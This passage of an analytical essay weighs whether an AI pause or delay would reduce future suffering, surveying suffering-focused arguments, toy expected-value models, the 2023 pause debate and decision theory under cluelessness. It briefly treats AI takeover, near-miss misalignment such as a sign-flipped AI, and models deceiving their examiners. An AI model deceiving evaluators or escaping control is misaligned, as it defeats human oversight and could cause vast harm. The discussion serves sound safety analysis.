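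A delay would leave more years in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could prevent settlement. But Gloor estimates about an 80–93% chance that such a catastrophe would only postpone settlement. The people who rebuilt civilisation might have worse values or more hostile politics than we do, so even a long setback could make the eventual outcome worse.

Calculations of the best date for AI usually leave this out because they count existential catastrophes rather than suffering. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Delay is then worthwhile as long as all other existential risks together add less than one point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes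 add about 0.0001 points a year, and nuclear war about 0.001. The strongest argument for hurrying is therefore that a well-aligned AI could help control the risks from new technologies such as synthetic biology.

Someone trying to reduce suffering can't simply adopt that result. A catastrophe that kept life on Earth forever would count as a total failure in this calculation, but it might involve far less suffering than a future that counts as a success. Gloor still says that people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risks, and should look for more cooperative ways to make the future less bad.

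### Why human control is no guarantee

The standard argument for delaying AI is that it makes human control of AI more likely. This would reduce suffering only if a future under human control contains less suffering than one controlled by an AI with its own goals. Tomasik tried to compare suffering in the two futures using "made-up estimates" in arbitrary units.

The uncontrolled AI gets 20 units for suffering in its robot workers and subroutines, 80 for painful experiments and simulations it runs for science, and 10 for the chance that it does something people would consider crazy. The largest entry, 100, is for the possibility that it finds a way to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting, with more suffering in it. The total is 210.

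Tomasik gives an AI inspired by human values 30 for workers and subroutines, 60 for science and 70 for enlarging the universe. The last two figures are lower than for the uncontrolled AI, partly because humans have some empathy. But human values also bring dangers, for which Tomasik adds 100 for simulations that people want for their own sake (such as games with conscious victims), 15 for sadists with access to computing power, and 3.2 for wild or simulated nature. Tomasik subtracts 50 for ways of reducing suffering that nobody has thought of yet. The total is 228.2, slightly worse than for the uncontrolled AI.

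Later in the same essay, Tomasik writes that a first guess may favour the human-inspired AI, and that controlled AI seems more likely to be good than bad. The essay's figures don't support this, but the two totals differ by less than 9%, and changing one entry could reverse their order or greatly widen the gap. For example, an uncontrolled AI with the goal of minimising something might try to shrink the universe instead of enlarging it. Tomasik would then replace the 100 units of suffering with perhaps 50 units of prevented suffering, and the uncontrolled AI's total would fall from 210 to 60.

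One reason behind the figures is that an AI could be indifferent to some of the minds it creates. People value minds, or at least activities that tend to involve them, so an AI that shares human values will probably create more minds than one that makes paperclips. If its designers care only about humans, it might ignore the animals in a nature simulation or the characters in a game. Gloor worries that designers could fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out minds they would have cared about after more thought, such as insect-like digital minds. An AI with random goals would be equally indifferent to such minds but would have less reason to create them.

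Another reason is cruelty. Sotala and Gloor mention the Roman games, and that many people today still want criminals to suffer severely. With advanced technology, a society could keep convicts alive indefinitely to punish them. Or the makers of the first superintelligence might give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Most owners would probably do nothing terrible, but among billions of people some would.

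Human values also make an AI a target for the threats that surrogate goals are meant to defuse. A rival could threaten to create suffering minds, but it would gain nothing by doing so if the other AI cared only about paperclips.

There are good replies to some of this pessimism. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy": they tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, and better technology often provides an easier alternative. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and cultured meat could do the same for factory farming. West accepts that efficiency could also lead to suffering, for instance in games full of sentient characters. Carl Shulman argues that a civilisation with even a weak preference for kindness might use some of its resources to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and that this could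 outweigh all the suffering. That would reassure someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, but not someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, because all of the suffering would still occur.

Human control probably reduces expected suffering, because most people dislike suffering and very few want to maximise it. Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work for roughly this reason. But the benefit is smaller and less certain for someone focused on reducing suffering than for someone whose main concern is human survival.

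### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose values are almost right, but wrong in a small way that leads to far more suffering than an AI indifferent to suffering would cause. Tomasik describes two imaginary examples in an essay for the website Reducing Suffering.

In the first, called SignFlip, an AI has a perfect formula for everything humans value and instructions to make the result as large as possible. A fault inserts a minus sign, so the AI makes the result as small as possible and fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people would find most horrifying. Tomasik regards this as a toy example, because error-correcting memory and independent checks would catch simple faults. But people make mistakes of this kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a hacker's email was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". The attackers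 got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

The other example, MisconfiguredMinds, is a little more realistic. People ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of beings with severe depression or anxiety. The suffering is a side effect, so each galaxy would contain far less of it than in SignFlip.

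A paperclip maximiser has almost no chance of failing in either way, because nobody has pointed it towards human values. A perfectly aligned AI wouldn't fail like this either. The danger comes from partly aligned AI. Tomasik compares this risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of 0% or 100%, and the most at some rate in between. More alignment research raises the risk of near misses if the world hasn't yet reached the peak, and lowers it if the world is past the peak.

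The effect of a delay is very hard to judge because nobody knows at what level of alignment the danger is greatest, or how close the world is to that level. A ten-year delay might take alignment from hopeless to almost good enough, which in this one respect would be worse than no delay, while a thirty-year delay might take it past the danger altogether.

What researchers do with the time also matters. Tomasik thinks the risk is highest when an AI's goals are close to human values but people can no longer shut it off. That is another reason to favour designs that people can continue to correct. Gloor rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them.

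### A model with four outcomes

A small model with invented numbers shows how much expected suffering depends on the chance of a near miss. Suppose that human-controlled AI leads to 10 units of suffering, uncontrolled AI to 20, and a near miss to 500. A future in which nobody settles space counts as 0, because suffering on one planet is too small to register on this scale. The table gives each outcome's probability without a delay and with two possible delays.

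| Outcome | Suffering | No delay | Delay A | Delay B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-controlled AI | 10 | 50% | 58% | 57.5% |
| Uncontrolled AI | 20 | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| Near miss | 500 | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |
| No space settlement | 0 | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| **Expected suffering** | | **23** | **22** | **24.45** |

Without a delay, expected suffering is 0.50 × 10 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.02 × 500 + 0.08 × 0, or 23 units. Near misses have a probability of only 2%, but they contribute 10 of the 23 units.

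Delay A gives alignment researchers enough time to make uncontrolled AI nine percentage points less likely. Most of that probability goes to human control, and expected suffering falls to 22. Delay B is the same except that half a percentage point moves from human control to near misses. Expected suffering then rises to 24.45 instead, which makes Delay B harmful.

Each percentage point that moves from human control to near misses adds 4.9 units, so a shift of about a fifth of a point would cancel the one unit that Delay A saves. No forecaster can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely.

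A small change in the chance of a near miss can also favor delay, so this isn't an argument against it. If the extra time reduced that chance from 2% to 1.5% and raised the chance of human control by the same amount, expected suffering would fall to 19.55. That is a much bigger improvement than Delay A achieves by making uncontrolled AI far less likely.

The result also depends on the other values. Suppose human-controlled AI is slightly worse than uncontrolled AI, in the same ratio as Tomasik's totals of 228.2 and 210. If uncontrolled AI stays at 20, human-controlled AI is about 21.7. Delay A then reduces expected suffering by only 0.06 units, and its entire advantage comes from the extra percentage point of futures without space settlement.

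The calculation's most serious flaw is that it gives each outcome a fixed amount of suffering. Human control could mean anything from a careful, compassionate world to one where torture is legal, and people favour more time for reflection largely because they think it would move us towards the first. If Delay B also reduced the suffering in human-controlled futures from 10 units to 7, the total would be about 22.7 and the delay would be worthwhile after all. A selective slowdown could instead increase the suffering in those futures by putting crueller people in charge.

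The model also doesn't account separately for wars or threats between AI systems, which are a large part of what the Center on Long-Term Risk now studies. It leaves out the suffering that continues during the delay. And it doesn't distinguish between causes of delay, although a treaty between great powers would probably change the probabilities very differently from a ban in one country.

Critics would most likely dispute the figure of 500. Gloor, who takes near misses seriously, thinks the vast majority of flawed attempts at alignment would cause no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI. If 19 near misses out of 20 produced 20 units each, the remaining one would have to produce about 9,600 for the average to reach 500.

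Tomasik also gives reasons why near misses might not be especially bad. An AI with roughly human values might avoid the worst agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no inhibition about running useful but excruciating simulations. A near-miss AI with a distorted idea of what minds are might also create far fewer minds than a fully aligned one would.

But 500 could also be much too low. Tomasik suggests, purely for illustration, that the future might by default contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering, while SignFlip would produce the maximum. If only one near miss in 10,000 were a complete reversal, and a reversal were a million times as bad as human-controlled AI, reversals alone would bring the average to at least 1,000. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall than other failures.

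With the probabilities in the table, Delay B increases suffering only if the average near miss is worse than 210 units. At 100 units, expected suffering is 15 without the delay and 14.45 with it. So two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether the delay reduces suffering, if one thinks near misses are five times as bad as the other does.

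## Whether an AI pause would reduce suffering

The four-outcome model represents a delay as a number of extra years, but a real delay would come from a law, a treaty or an agreement between companies. Its terms would determine who has to stop and when they may start again, which could affect future suffering as much as the delay's length. Magnus Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* is the main suffering-focused essay on such a policy.

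### Vinding's argument

Vinding argues that people who stay in control of AI could also use it to cause terrible suffering. Humans have many moral failings, and competition between groups would push them towards bad choices whether or not they had AI under control. Much of the discussion considers only two outcomes, a bad one in which humanity loses control of AI and goes extinct, and a good one in which it keeps control. People compare their estimates of the bad outcome, which they call "p(doom)". Vinding accepts that campaigners may have reasons to talk this way, but thinks the picture is not accurate "even to a first approximation".

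Vinding shows how open the comparison is by reporting that Tomasik gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AI. Tomasik is unsure which future would be worse, but one could still be far worse than the other.

Vinding concludes that avoiding horrific human-controlled futures is roughly as urgent as avoiding horrific AI-controlled ones. A pause meant to preserve human control addresses only the danger of AI-controlled futures. Vinding strongly agrees with pause advocates that such futures could be horrific, and thinks too few people take this seriously.

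The essay offers little support for the idea that the two are equally urgent. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have much more power than humanity has now, so it could cause suffering on a far larger scale. But people who controlled a superintelligence would have that power too, so the comparison depends more on what each would do with it. Even if the two aren't equally urgent, the argument works as long as human-controlled futures account for a large share of the worst risks. This is plausible because some of the worst possibilities, such as endless punishment and games with conscious victims, start with something people want.

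Vinding's doubt that realistic pauses would do good extends to nearly all impartial value systems, including those that give suffering no special priority, and Vinding considers most pause advocates overconfident. Vinding doesn't argue the point in detail, and refers readers to a critique by Nora Belrose. Vinding sees more promise in worst-case AI safety and in persuading more people to prioritize s-risks, but doesn't oppose pause advocacy.

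### The 2023 AI Pause Debate

Belrose wrote that critique for the AI Pause Debate, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that began in September 2023. Six months earlier, 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training AI systems. According to the debate's announcement, *Debate series* (2023), the letter was unlikely to succeed but had drawn a lot of attention to slowing AI as a strategy.

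The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, yet the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend that pause. Alexander sorts the positions into five groups.

| Proposal | What would happen | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pause | Labs stop training larger models for a fixed period, such as six months | Progress may jump afterwards, and careful labs lose ground |
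| Surgical pause | Leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | They may not know when that is, or how big their lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Development waits until an agency can examine the most powerful models | An AI might deceive its examiners |
| Total stop | Governments ban further development | Better chips and methods eventually put AI within reach of small groups |
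| No pause | Development continues as now | Society has less time to prepare |

*Deconfusing pauses* also distinguishes a moratorium, which aims to prevent advanced AI for a long time and needs unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing development, which governments can do through ordinary regulation and economic measures.

David Manheim, one of the participants, came to think that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little about values. Optimists about alignment opposed pausing, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. For someone focused on suffering, better evidence about alignment wouldn't settle whether a pause is good, because a well-aligned AI could still serve cruel or indifferent people.

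### How a pause could backfire

A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and can make progress jump when the pause ends. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow by only about 15% during a six-month pause, but 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

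Falling compute prices alone make the overhang a minor problem for a short pause and a serious one for a long pause. The overhang could also grow if companies keep building data centres during the pause and researchers develop better training methods on small models. Developers could then use all of these advances at once when the pause ends.

When AI improves gradually, each system is only a little more capable than the last, and developers can use older systems they understand to help check newer ones. Belrose thinks almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, when developers can't do this. Gradual progress also makes some of the worst sources of suffering easier to prevent. If a model has spiteful tendencies, or a mistaken idea of which beings can suffer, its developers have a better chance of correcting the flaw while the model is still weak.

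Belrose also expects alignment research to get worse during a pause, because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading system of the time. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thinks much of the theory they produced was misleading.

A pause that doesn't bind every developer could be worse than no pause. Belrose doubts that every capable country would sign a treaty, given the economic and military rewards for staying out. In countries that did sign, secret labs could rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign employers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that a pause might exempt national security, which would shift AI development from civilian companies to the military. That shift would especially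 worry people concerned about threats between AI systems, since armed forces rely heavily on threats.

Bostrom's main calculations favour fairly fast development. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, so launching it increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. He counts only people alive today and deliberately leaves out digital minds, so the calculations are little help in estimating future suffering. But he also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and the list doesn't depend on those assumptions.

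Several of the fourteen risks would come from campaigning for a pause, even if no pause followed. If campaigners warn of a disaster and none happens, people may ignore later warnings. AI companies might unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers, and some campaigners might turn to violence. But Bostrom notes that a failed campaign could increase funding for AI safety, as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

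A temporary pause could also become permanent. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the debate that moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering were supposed to be temporary but became lasting bans. Alexander reports Barnett's view that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang, or need increasingly draconian international pressure to sustain it. Alexander thinks it's silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working.

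How much a permanent pause matters depends on one's values. Bostrom fears that it would prevent the immense benefits of superintelligence. Someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering would lose much less, and might gain if the pause also kept civilisation from spreading through space. That person has more reason to worry about enforcement, because a world government with total surveillance and no rivals could stay cruel for a very long time. If that government ever ended the pause, it would probably control the AI that followed.

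### Pauses with better terms

A conditional pause begins when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as hack into computers or spread copies of itself. It ends when the model's developers can show that they have adequate safeguards. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for such pauses in the 2023 debate.

Waiting to pause until a model fails a test addresses some of the objections. Alignment researchers get more capable models to study, and the pause is less likely to come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse to try again, a danger Bostrom also lists. A conditional pause is also easier to agree to, because nobody has to stop until the test is failed. In Bostrom's own models, the best approach is often similar, with quick progress up to roughly human-level AI and then a brief pause before full deployment.

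But a pause that starts late has to be short if a less careful rival is close behind. In Alexander's example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years away, so the ideal pause lasts just under two years. But the leader may misjudge the gap or miss the last safe moment to pause. *We're not ready* (2023) describes a more cautious version, in which developers alternate small increases in scale with pauses, possibly for decades. Small steps would also limit how much of the overhang they could release at once.

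Whether a conditional pause reduces suffering depends heavily on the tests it uses. A pause that ends once models reliably obey their developers would not protect against a developer with cruel aims, and a test of hacking ability won't show whether a model is sadistic. Suffering-focused researchers could propose tests for spite, or for bargaining commitments that make conflict between AI systems more likely. They could do this without taking a position on when a pause should begin.

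Limits on hardware would reduce the overhang directly. Governments could monitor high-performance chips and ban their export to countries that stay outside the agreement. But most pause proposals in 2023 didn't cover research on better chips, and Belrose thinks this research would be much harder to stop politically, because the same chips have many uses in science, business and consumer electronics. If the research continues, export bans and other restrictions gradually lose their effect. With computing power per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, ordinary progress would take a little over eight years to cancel a tenfold increase in the cost of computing. Governments could also lift the pause slowly, but Belrose doubts that they would stick to a careful schedule.

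An early pause might make later ones easier if it leaves working institutions behind. Manheim wanted an agency that would approve small models quickly and examine the most advanced ones for signs of danger. There is some historical evidence for both sides. In the debate, Gerald Monroe stressed that many countries built nuclear weapons despite the danger. Manheim replied that arms treaties had achieved something and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than would have without the treaties. He also cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Belrose thinks governments would have far stronger reasons to cheat on an AI ban, because advanced AI would be so much more useful than any technology they have banned before.

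Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a newer proposal in which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown and delay superintelligence until 2040, while companies in several countries continue to make slow progress. This would leave a smaller stockpile than a complete stop, but it needs the kind of international deal that Belrose considers unlikely.

### Problems that alignment leaves unsolved

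A pause would give researchers more time for alignment. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Dickens (2026) argues that it would also help with problems that remain even if alignment succeeds. Dickens lists misuse, AI that ignores animals, the welfare of AI systems, s-risks from conflict, the gradual disempowerment of humanity, permanent mass unemployment, power grabs by malevolent people, and moral error. Dickens thinks the future could be catastrophically bad if even one of these remains unsolved, so work on any single problem achieves little, whereas a pause gives people more time for all of them.

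To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose people have an 80% chance of solving each of eight independent problems in time. Their chance of solving all eight is about 17%. Research that guaranteed a solution to one problem would raise this to 21%, but a pause that raised each chance to 85% would raise it to 27%.

Dickens also argues that people can't leave these problems for a superintelligence to solve. If its values are fixed, its makers must answer the moral questions correctly first. If it is corrigible, meaning it obeys the people in charge and lets them change its goals, the first people to control it could use it to take over the world. A commenter suggested an AI that refuses to help with power grabs but accepts changes many groups have approved through a legitimate process. Dickens replied that nobody knows how to build such a rule into an AI, and that people would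 have to be very sure of any value they made permanent.

Dickens mentions animals, AI welfare and s-risks from conflict only in the post's list, without estimating how much suffering they could involve or explaining how a pause would reduce it. The clearest example of an s-risk is in the comments, where Dickens writes that a power struggle over superintelligence could end in something worse than extinction if vindictive winners tortured their enemies for eternity. Vinding also worries about horrific futures under human control. Dickens also discusses near misses in the comments, citing Max Harms's argument that a small mistake does less damage in a purely corrigible AI than in one with values of its own.

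The all-or-nothing reasoning doesn't fully apply to suffering, because suffering from different causes adds up. If researchers make wars between AI systems less likely, they reduce expected suffering even if mass unemployment continues and people go on ignoring animals. Dickens is concerned with the permanent loss of most of the future's potential for flourishing, which a single unsolved problem might cause. Work on a single problem is therefore more valuable on a suffering-focused view than in Dickens's argument.

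Whether a pause would help also depends on who uses the extra time. In a companion post, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), Dickens writes that companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore post-alignment problems, apart from a weak effort by Anthropic on a few of them. This makes a pause look more necessary. But most people also care little about AI welfare, wild animals, or simulated people whom one AI tortures to pressure another. Dickens admits that a pause might not help with these problems, and that an aligned superintelligence might handle them better than humans would.

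The same post observes that comparable philosophical problems have seen little progress in 300 years, so researchers are unlikely to solve these ones in ten. That is a good argument against relying on research, but it also suggests that a ten-year pause wouldn't be enough. *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* contains an argument that a long, vigilant period of reflection is the best option even by suffering-focused standards. If the reflection has to last for generations, the problems of overhang and enforcement apply in full again.

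Other preparations might need much less time because they don't require a complete theory of ethics. Examples are a law against cruelty to digital minds and a tested method for stopping threats between AI systems from escalating. A few extra years could make a big difference to this work, which is the best suffering-focused reason to want a pause. Dickens concludes that campaigning for a pause may not be the best thing to do, but that nothing else looks clearly better.

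### Vinding's argument two years later

AI has advanced very quickly since Vinding's essay came out in June 2024. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model can complete half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR puts it at up to 27 hours for public models. The Center for Reducing Suffering regards this trend as a clear sign that much more powerful systems are coming, but also takes seriously the view that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. A gradual spread would leave more time for targeted work and reduce the need for a pause.

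Vinding's criticism of the two-outcome framing has held up best. Some researchers have become much more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. If the optimists are right, more of the remaining danger lies in what people do with AI they control. Ten years ago, Dickens was fairly confident that human values, properly thought through, would include concern for all sentient beings. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* (2026), Dickens is no longer sure that aligned AI would be good for them.

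Vinding's criticism is not a reason to reject every pause, because it was aimed mainly at people who wanted to keep humans in control. A campaigner who wants time to prevent horrific human-controlled futures can agree with Vinding about the framing and still want a pause.

The benefit of a realistic pause is now more uncertain for some kinds of pause than for others. Belrose was writing about the pauses that governments seemed likely to adopt in 2023. A pause today would leave alignment researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, so the objection that they would have nothing good to study is much weaker. A pause is also less likely to come too early. But leaving some developers out is probably a bigger problem than it was, because a rival who ignores the pause gains more in a year when progress is this fast. A pause in one country could easily increase future suffering. A conditional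 pause that covers the leading countries and their chips has a better chance of reducing it, though that still depends on how people use the time.

Vinding's preference for other work depends partly on whether that work can have an effect soon enough. In *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (2026), Dickens argues that if superintelligence is coming soon and alignment isn't on track, most work on behalf of animals and other non-human minds will achieve nothing, which leaves pause advocacy, safety regulation and alignment research. James Faville objected in a comment that research on decision theory could still help people make an unaligned AI less harmful to sentient beings, which is close to the aim of worst-case AI safety. Faville also pointed out that AI research assistants could do a great deal of thinking in a short time.

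Pause campaigns also need time, and there is still little evidence that they work. In a comment on Dickens's 2026 post, a volunteer with no technical training described lobbying three Arizona politicians. A member of Congress came to support a ban on superintelligence, but only privately, and a state legislator introduced a transparency bill. These results are impressive for one volunteer but fall far short of an international pause.

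Vinding's case for continuing to study how AI systems bargain is still convincing for researchers who already do that work. It is weaker for someone who is good at persuading politicians and has little to add to research on surrogate goals. If governments start negotiating a pause, that person could press them to include tests for cruelty and protections for digital minds, which negotiators might otherwise leave out.

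## What to do when the sign is unknown

Someone who has weighed all these arguments may still be unable to tell whether slowing AI down would increase or reduce suffering. That doubt doesn't by itself justify the natural reaction of leaving AI's speed alone and working on something else, because people can be very unsure about a question and still lean toward one answer.

### Acting on a slight difference

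In the four-outcome model, Delay A reduced expected suffering by 1 unit, and Delay B, which made near misses slightly more likely, raised it by 1.45. Someone unsure which one a real delay would resemble might assign 60% probability to A and 40% to B. The average effect is then 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1.45, or −0.02 units. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the best average outcome, so this person should favour the delay, however slight the difference.

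If the probability of A were 59%, the average would be +0.0045 and the same person should oppose the delay. The two options are equally good only at a probability of about 59.2%, so staying neutral has no special status.

A lot can be at stake even when the odds are close to even. Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human control would mean less suffering. An action with a 52% chance of preventing a million units of suffering and a 48% chance of adding a million prevents 40,000 units on average. Someone who has such probabilities and wants to reduce suffering needs a further reason not to act on them.

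### Low returns on effort

The simplest further reason is that the money could do more good elsewhere. The 0.02 units in the example are the benefit if a delay happens, but a campaign only makes a delay more likely. If it raises the chance of a delay by 1 in 1,000, it prevents 0.00002 units on average. Other work that prevents 0.01 units for the same money would do 500 times as much good.

In *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, Dung (2023) argues that any plan for preventing suffering in AI systems should be feasible. Feasibility depends on how hard it is to persuade someone to try the plan and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Dung assumes that a general slowdown or moratorium currently does badly on both counts. The United States and China are competing, the economic incentives are strong, and even an American government that wanted to slow AI down would have limited power over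 progress elsewhere. Small, local changes to the course of AI research may be much easier.

Dung assumes this with only a short defence, and politics may have changed since 2023. But the cost argument has the advantage of depending little on the sign. Even if the researcher became certain that the delay would be like A, the campaign would prevent only 0.001 units, a tenth of what the other work achieves.

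The argument doesn't cover choices that take almost no effort, such as signing a petition or voting in a referendum on a pause, because they don't divert effort from anything else. In these cases, someone with precise probabilities should choose the side with the better expected outcome.

### Waiting for better information

Learning whether a delay would reduce suffering can be worth much more than acting on a slight lean. Suppose the researcher's support would decide whether the delay happens, and a year of study would establish for certain whether it would be like A or B. There is a 60% chance that the answer is A, in which case the researcher backs the delay and suffering falls by 1 unit. Otherwise the researcher opposes it and nothing changes. On average, studying first reduces suffering by 0.6 units, thirty times as much as backing the delay straight away.

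No study would be that reliable. But acting on a study that was wrong 30% of the time would still prevent about 0.25 units on average, roughly twelve times as much as acting immediately. Waiting for the study would be worthwhile if the researcher had more than about an 8% chance of still being able to influence the decision afterwards.

All of this assumes that research can produce an answer, but it may not answer some of the relevant questions for a long time. Dung expects scientists to remain unsure which AI systems can suffer, because theories of consciousness conflict and most are too vague to apply to machines. Engineers can also build a system that shows a proposed sign of sentience but lacks the deeper features the sign was supposed to indicate. A researcher who expects to be just as unsure in ten years gains nothing by waiting.

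The value of information can also support a pause. If releasing a very powerful AI is irreversible and a delay isn't, a delay leaves people free to decide later, when they know more. This argument is weaker if the delay does lasting damage, for instance by handing the lead to careless developers. The value of information is also a good reason to do research before campaigning, but that reason gets weaker as powerful AI gets closer, so waiting shouldn't be a permanent policy.

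### A set of probabilities

In the example, the difference between 60% and 59% reverses the recommendation, but hardly anyone could justify choosing 60% over 59%. One response is that a rational person in this position shouldn't have a single probability.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves explores this idea in *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016), starting with a case where it isn't needed. Helping an old lady across the road delays her and her helper by a few seconds, which changes whom they pass on the way home, and eventually which children other people conceive. Everything those children do is partly a consequence of the help. These effects won't neatly cancel out, just as a random walk, where each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards, doesn't usually end where it started. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. So the chance that helping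 turns out better than not helping is only about 50%.

Greaves thinks this "simple" cluelessness is harmless. For every story in which helping leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. We should give both stories the same probability, so their contributions to the average cancel exactly, and the benefit to the old lady determines whether to help her.

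"Complex" cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to think each of two actions would tend to have better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save, but saving lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out.

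The speed of AI fits this description well. If AI slows down, people might use the extra time to think, but careful developers might lose their lead. These two considerations are not symmetrical, so giving them equal weight would be as arbitrary as any other split.

For such cases, Greaves considers replacing the single probability with a set of probability assignments, none privileged over the others. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities. Suppose the reasonable probabilities for Delay A range from 0% to 100%. The effect of a delay on expected suffering then ranges from −1 to +1.45. Under one common rule, an option is ruled out only if another does better on every assignment in the set. Refraining does better than delaying at +1.45 but worse at −1, so neither option is ruled out.

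This doesn't mean they are equally good. If they were, adding any small benefit to one would make it the better choice. But if the delay also brought a guaranteed benefit worth 0.1 units, the range would become −1.1 to +1.35, and both options would still be open.

Imprecise probabilities can still favor one option. If the evidence confined the probability of A to between 65% and 90%, the effect would range from about −0.76 to −0.14, and delaying would be better at every probability in that range. To stay neutral because of imprecision, a person has to believe that the reasonable probabilities fall on both sides of the break-even point.

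Even then, the rule permits campaigning for the delay as well as standing aside. Greaves also discusses a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if no alternative beats it on any assignment. In this example, that rule would make both options wrong. On another view, there is no fact about whether either option is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

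Greaves also gives two reasons for caution about this approach. First, the orthodox view, that people should settle on a probability and act on it, may be right. Second, many ordinary decisions have the same structure, such as which degree to take, whether to have children, or whether a government should go to war. Most people use their judgement in these cases and act. If that is reasonable, someone who refuses to take a side on AI needs to explain what makes AI different.

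### The same doubt about targeted work

Suppose the effect of a hypothetical piece of targeted work on expected suffering ranges from −0.5 to −0.1. The work beats doing nothing on every assignment, so doing nothing is ruled out. A researcher who avoids taking a side on the speed of AI development would want this result.

This doesn't yet show that the project is better than a delay. If someone could choose either one outright, the delay would do better on the assignment where it prevents 1 unit and worse where it adds 1.45. But a campaign that makes the delay more likely by 1 in 1,000 has an expected effect of only −0.001 to +0.00145 units. If both cost the same, the project does better than the campaign on every assignment. So the case for the project over the campaign depends on cost as well as on doubt about the sign.

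Suppose a colleague then points out a way the project could backfire, and its range widens to −0.5 to +0.2. On some assignments it now adds suffering, so it no longer beats either doing nothing or campaigning. This is true even though most of the range is still good, because counting how much of the range is good would mean weighting the assignments. Researchers used a set because nobody could justify any particular weights.

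In the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering* (2023), the interviewer suggests that research meant to prevent suffering in artificial minds could make such minds easier to create. Baumann agrees that efforts to reduce suffering can backfire in many ways. They might help malicious people or provoke a backlash that makes the subject part of the culture war, which Baumann considers perhaps the biggest danger.

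If an unclear sign is enough to rule out campaigning to speed up or slow down AI development, it may rule out targeted work too. This is the main objection to staying out of the debate over speed on those grounds.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni, who tentatively preferred targeted work in 2023, has since developed a much more general version of the objection. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people haven't conceived of many of the futures that matter and have only a vague idea of the rest. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one that leaves 1% of it to humans. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness, and it goes beyond ordinary uncertainty, where people can at least list the outcomes and say how good each would be.

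DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown possibilities cancel out the way the stories about the old lady do, because each new discovery is evidence about what else people have missed. For example, an advocate for digital minds might learn that public sympathy for these minds could help a misaligned AI take over. Nobody has a good way to work out whether the advocate should then expect more unpleasant surprises, or how many. The possibilities people think of are also a biased sample, because they depend on what those people read, whom they talk to, and whether they are looking for reasons to act.

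DiGiovanni illustrates the consequences with AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. The model sorts futures into those shaped by a rogue AI, by relatively benevolent humans, by relatively malevolent humans, and everything else. Each row of the table compares two sets of estimates, and a positive result means AI control work makes the future better overall.

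| What differs between the estimates | First result | Second result |
| --- | --- | --- |
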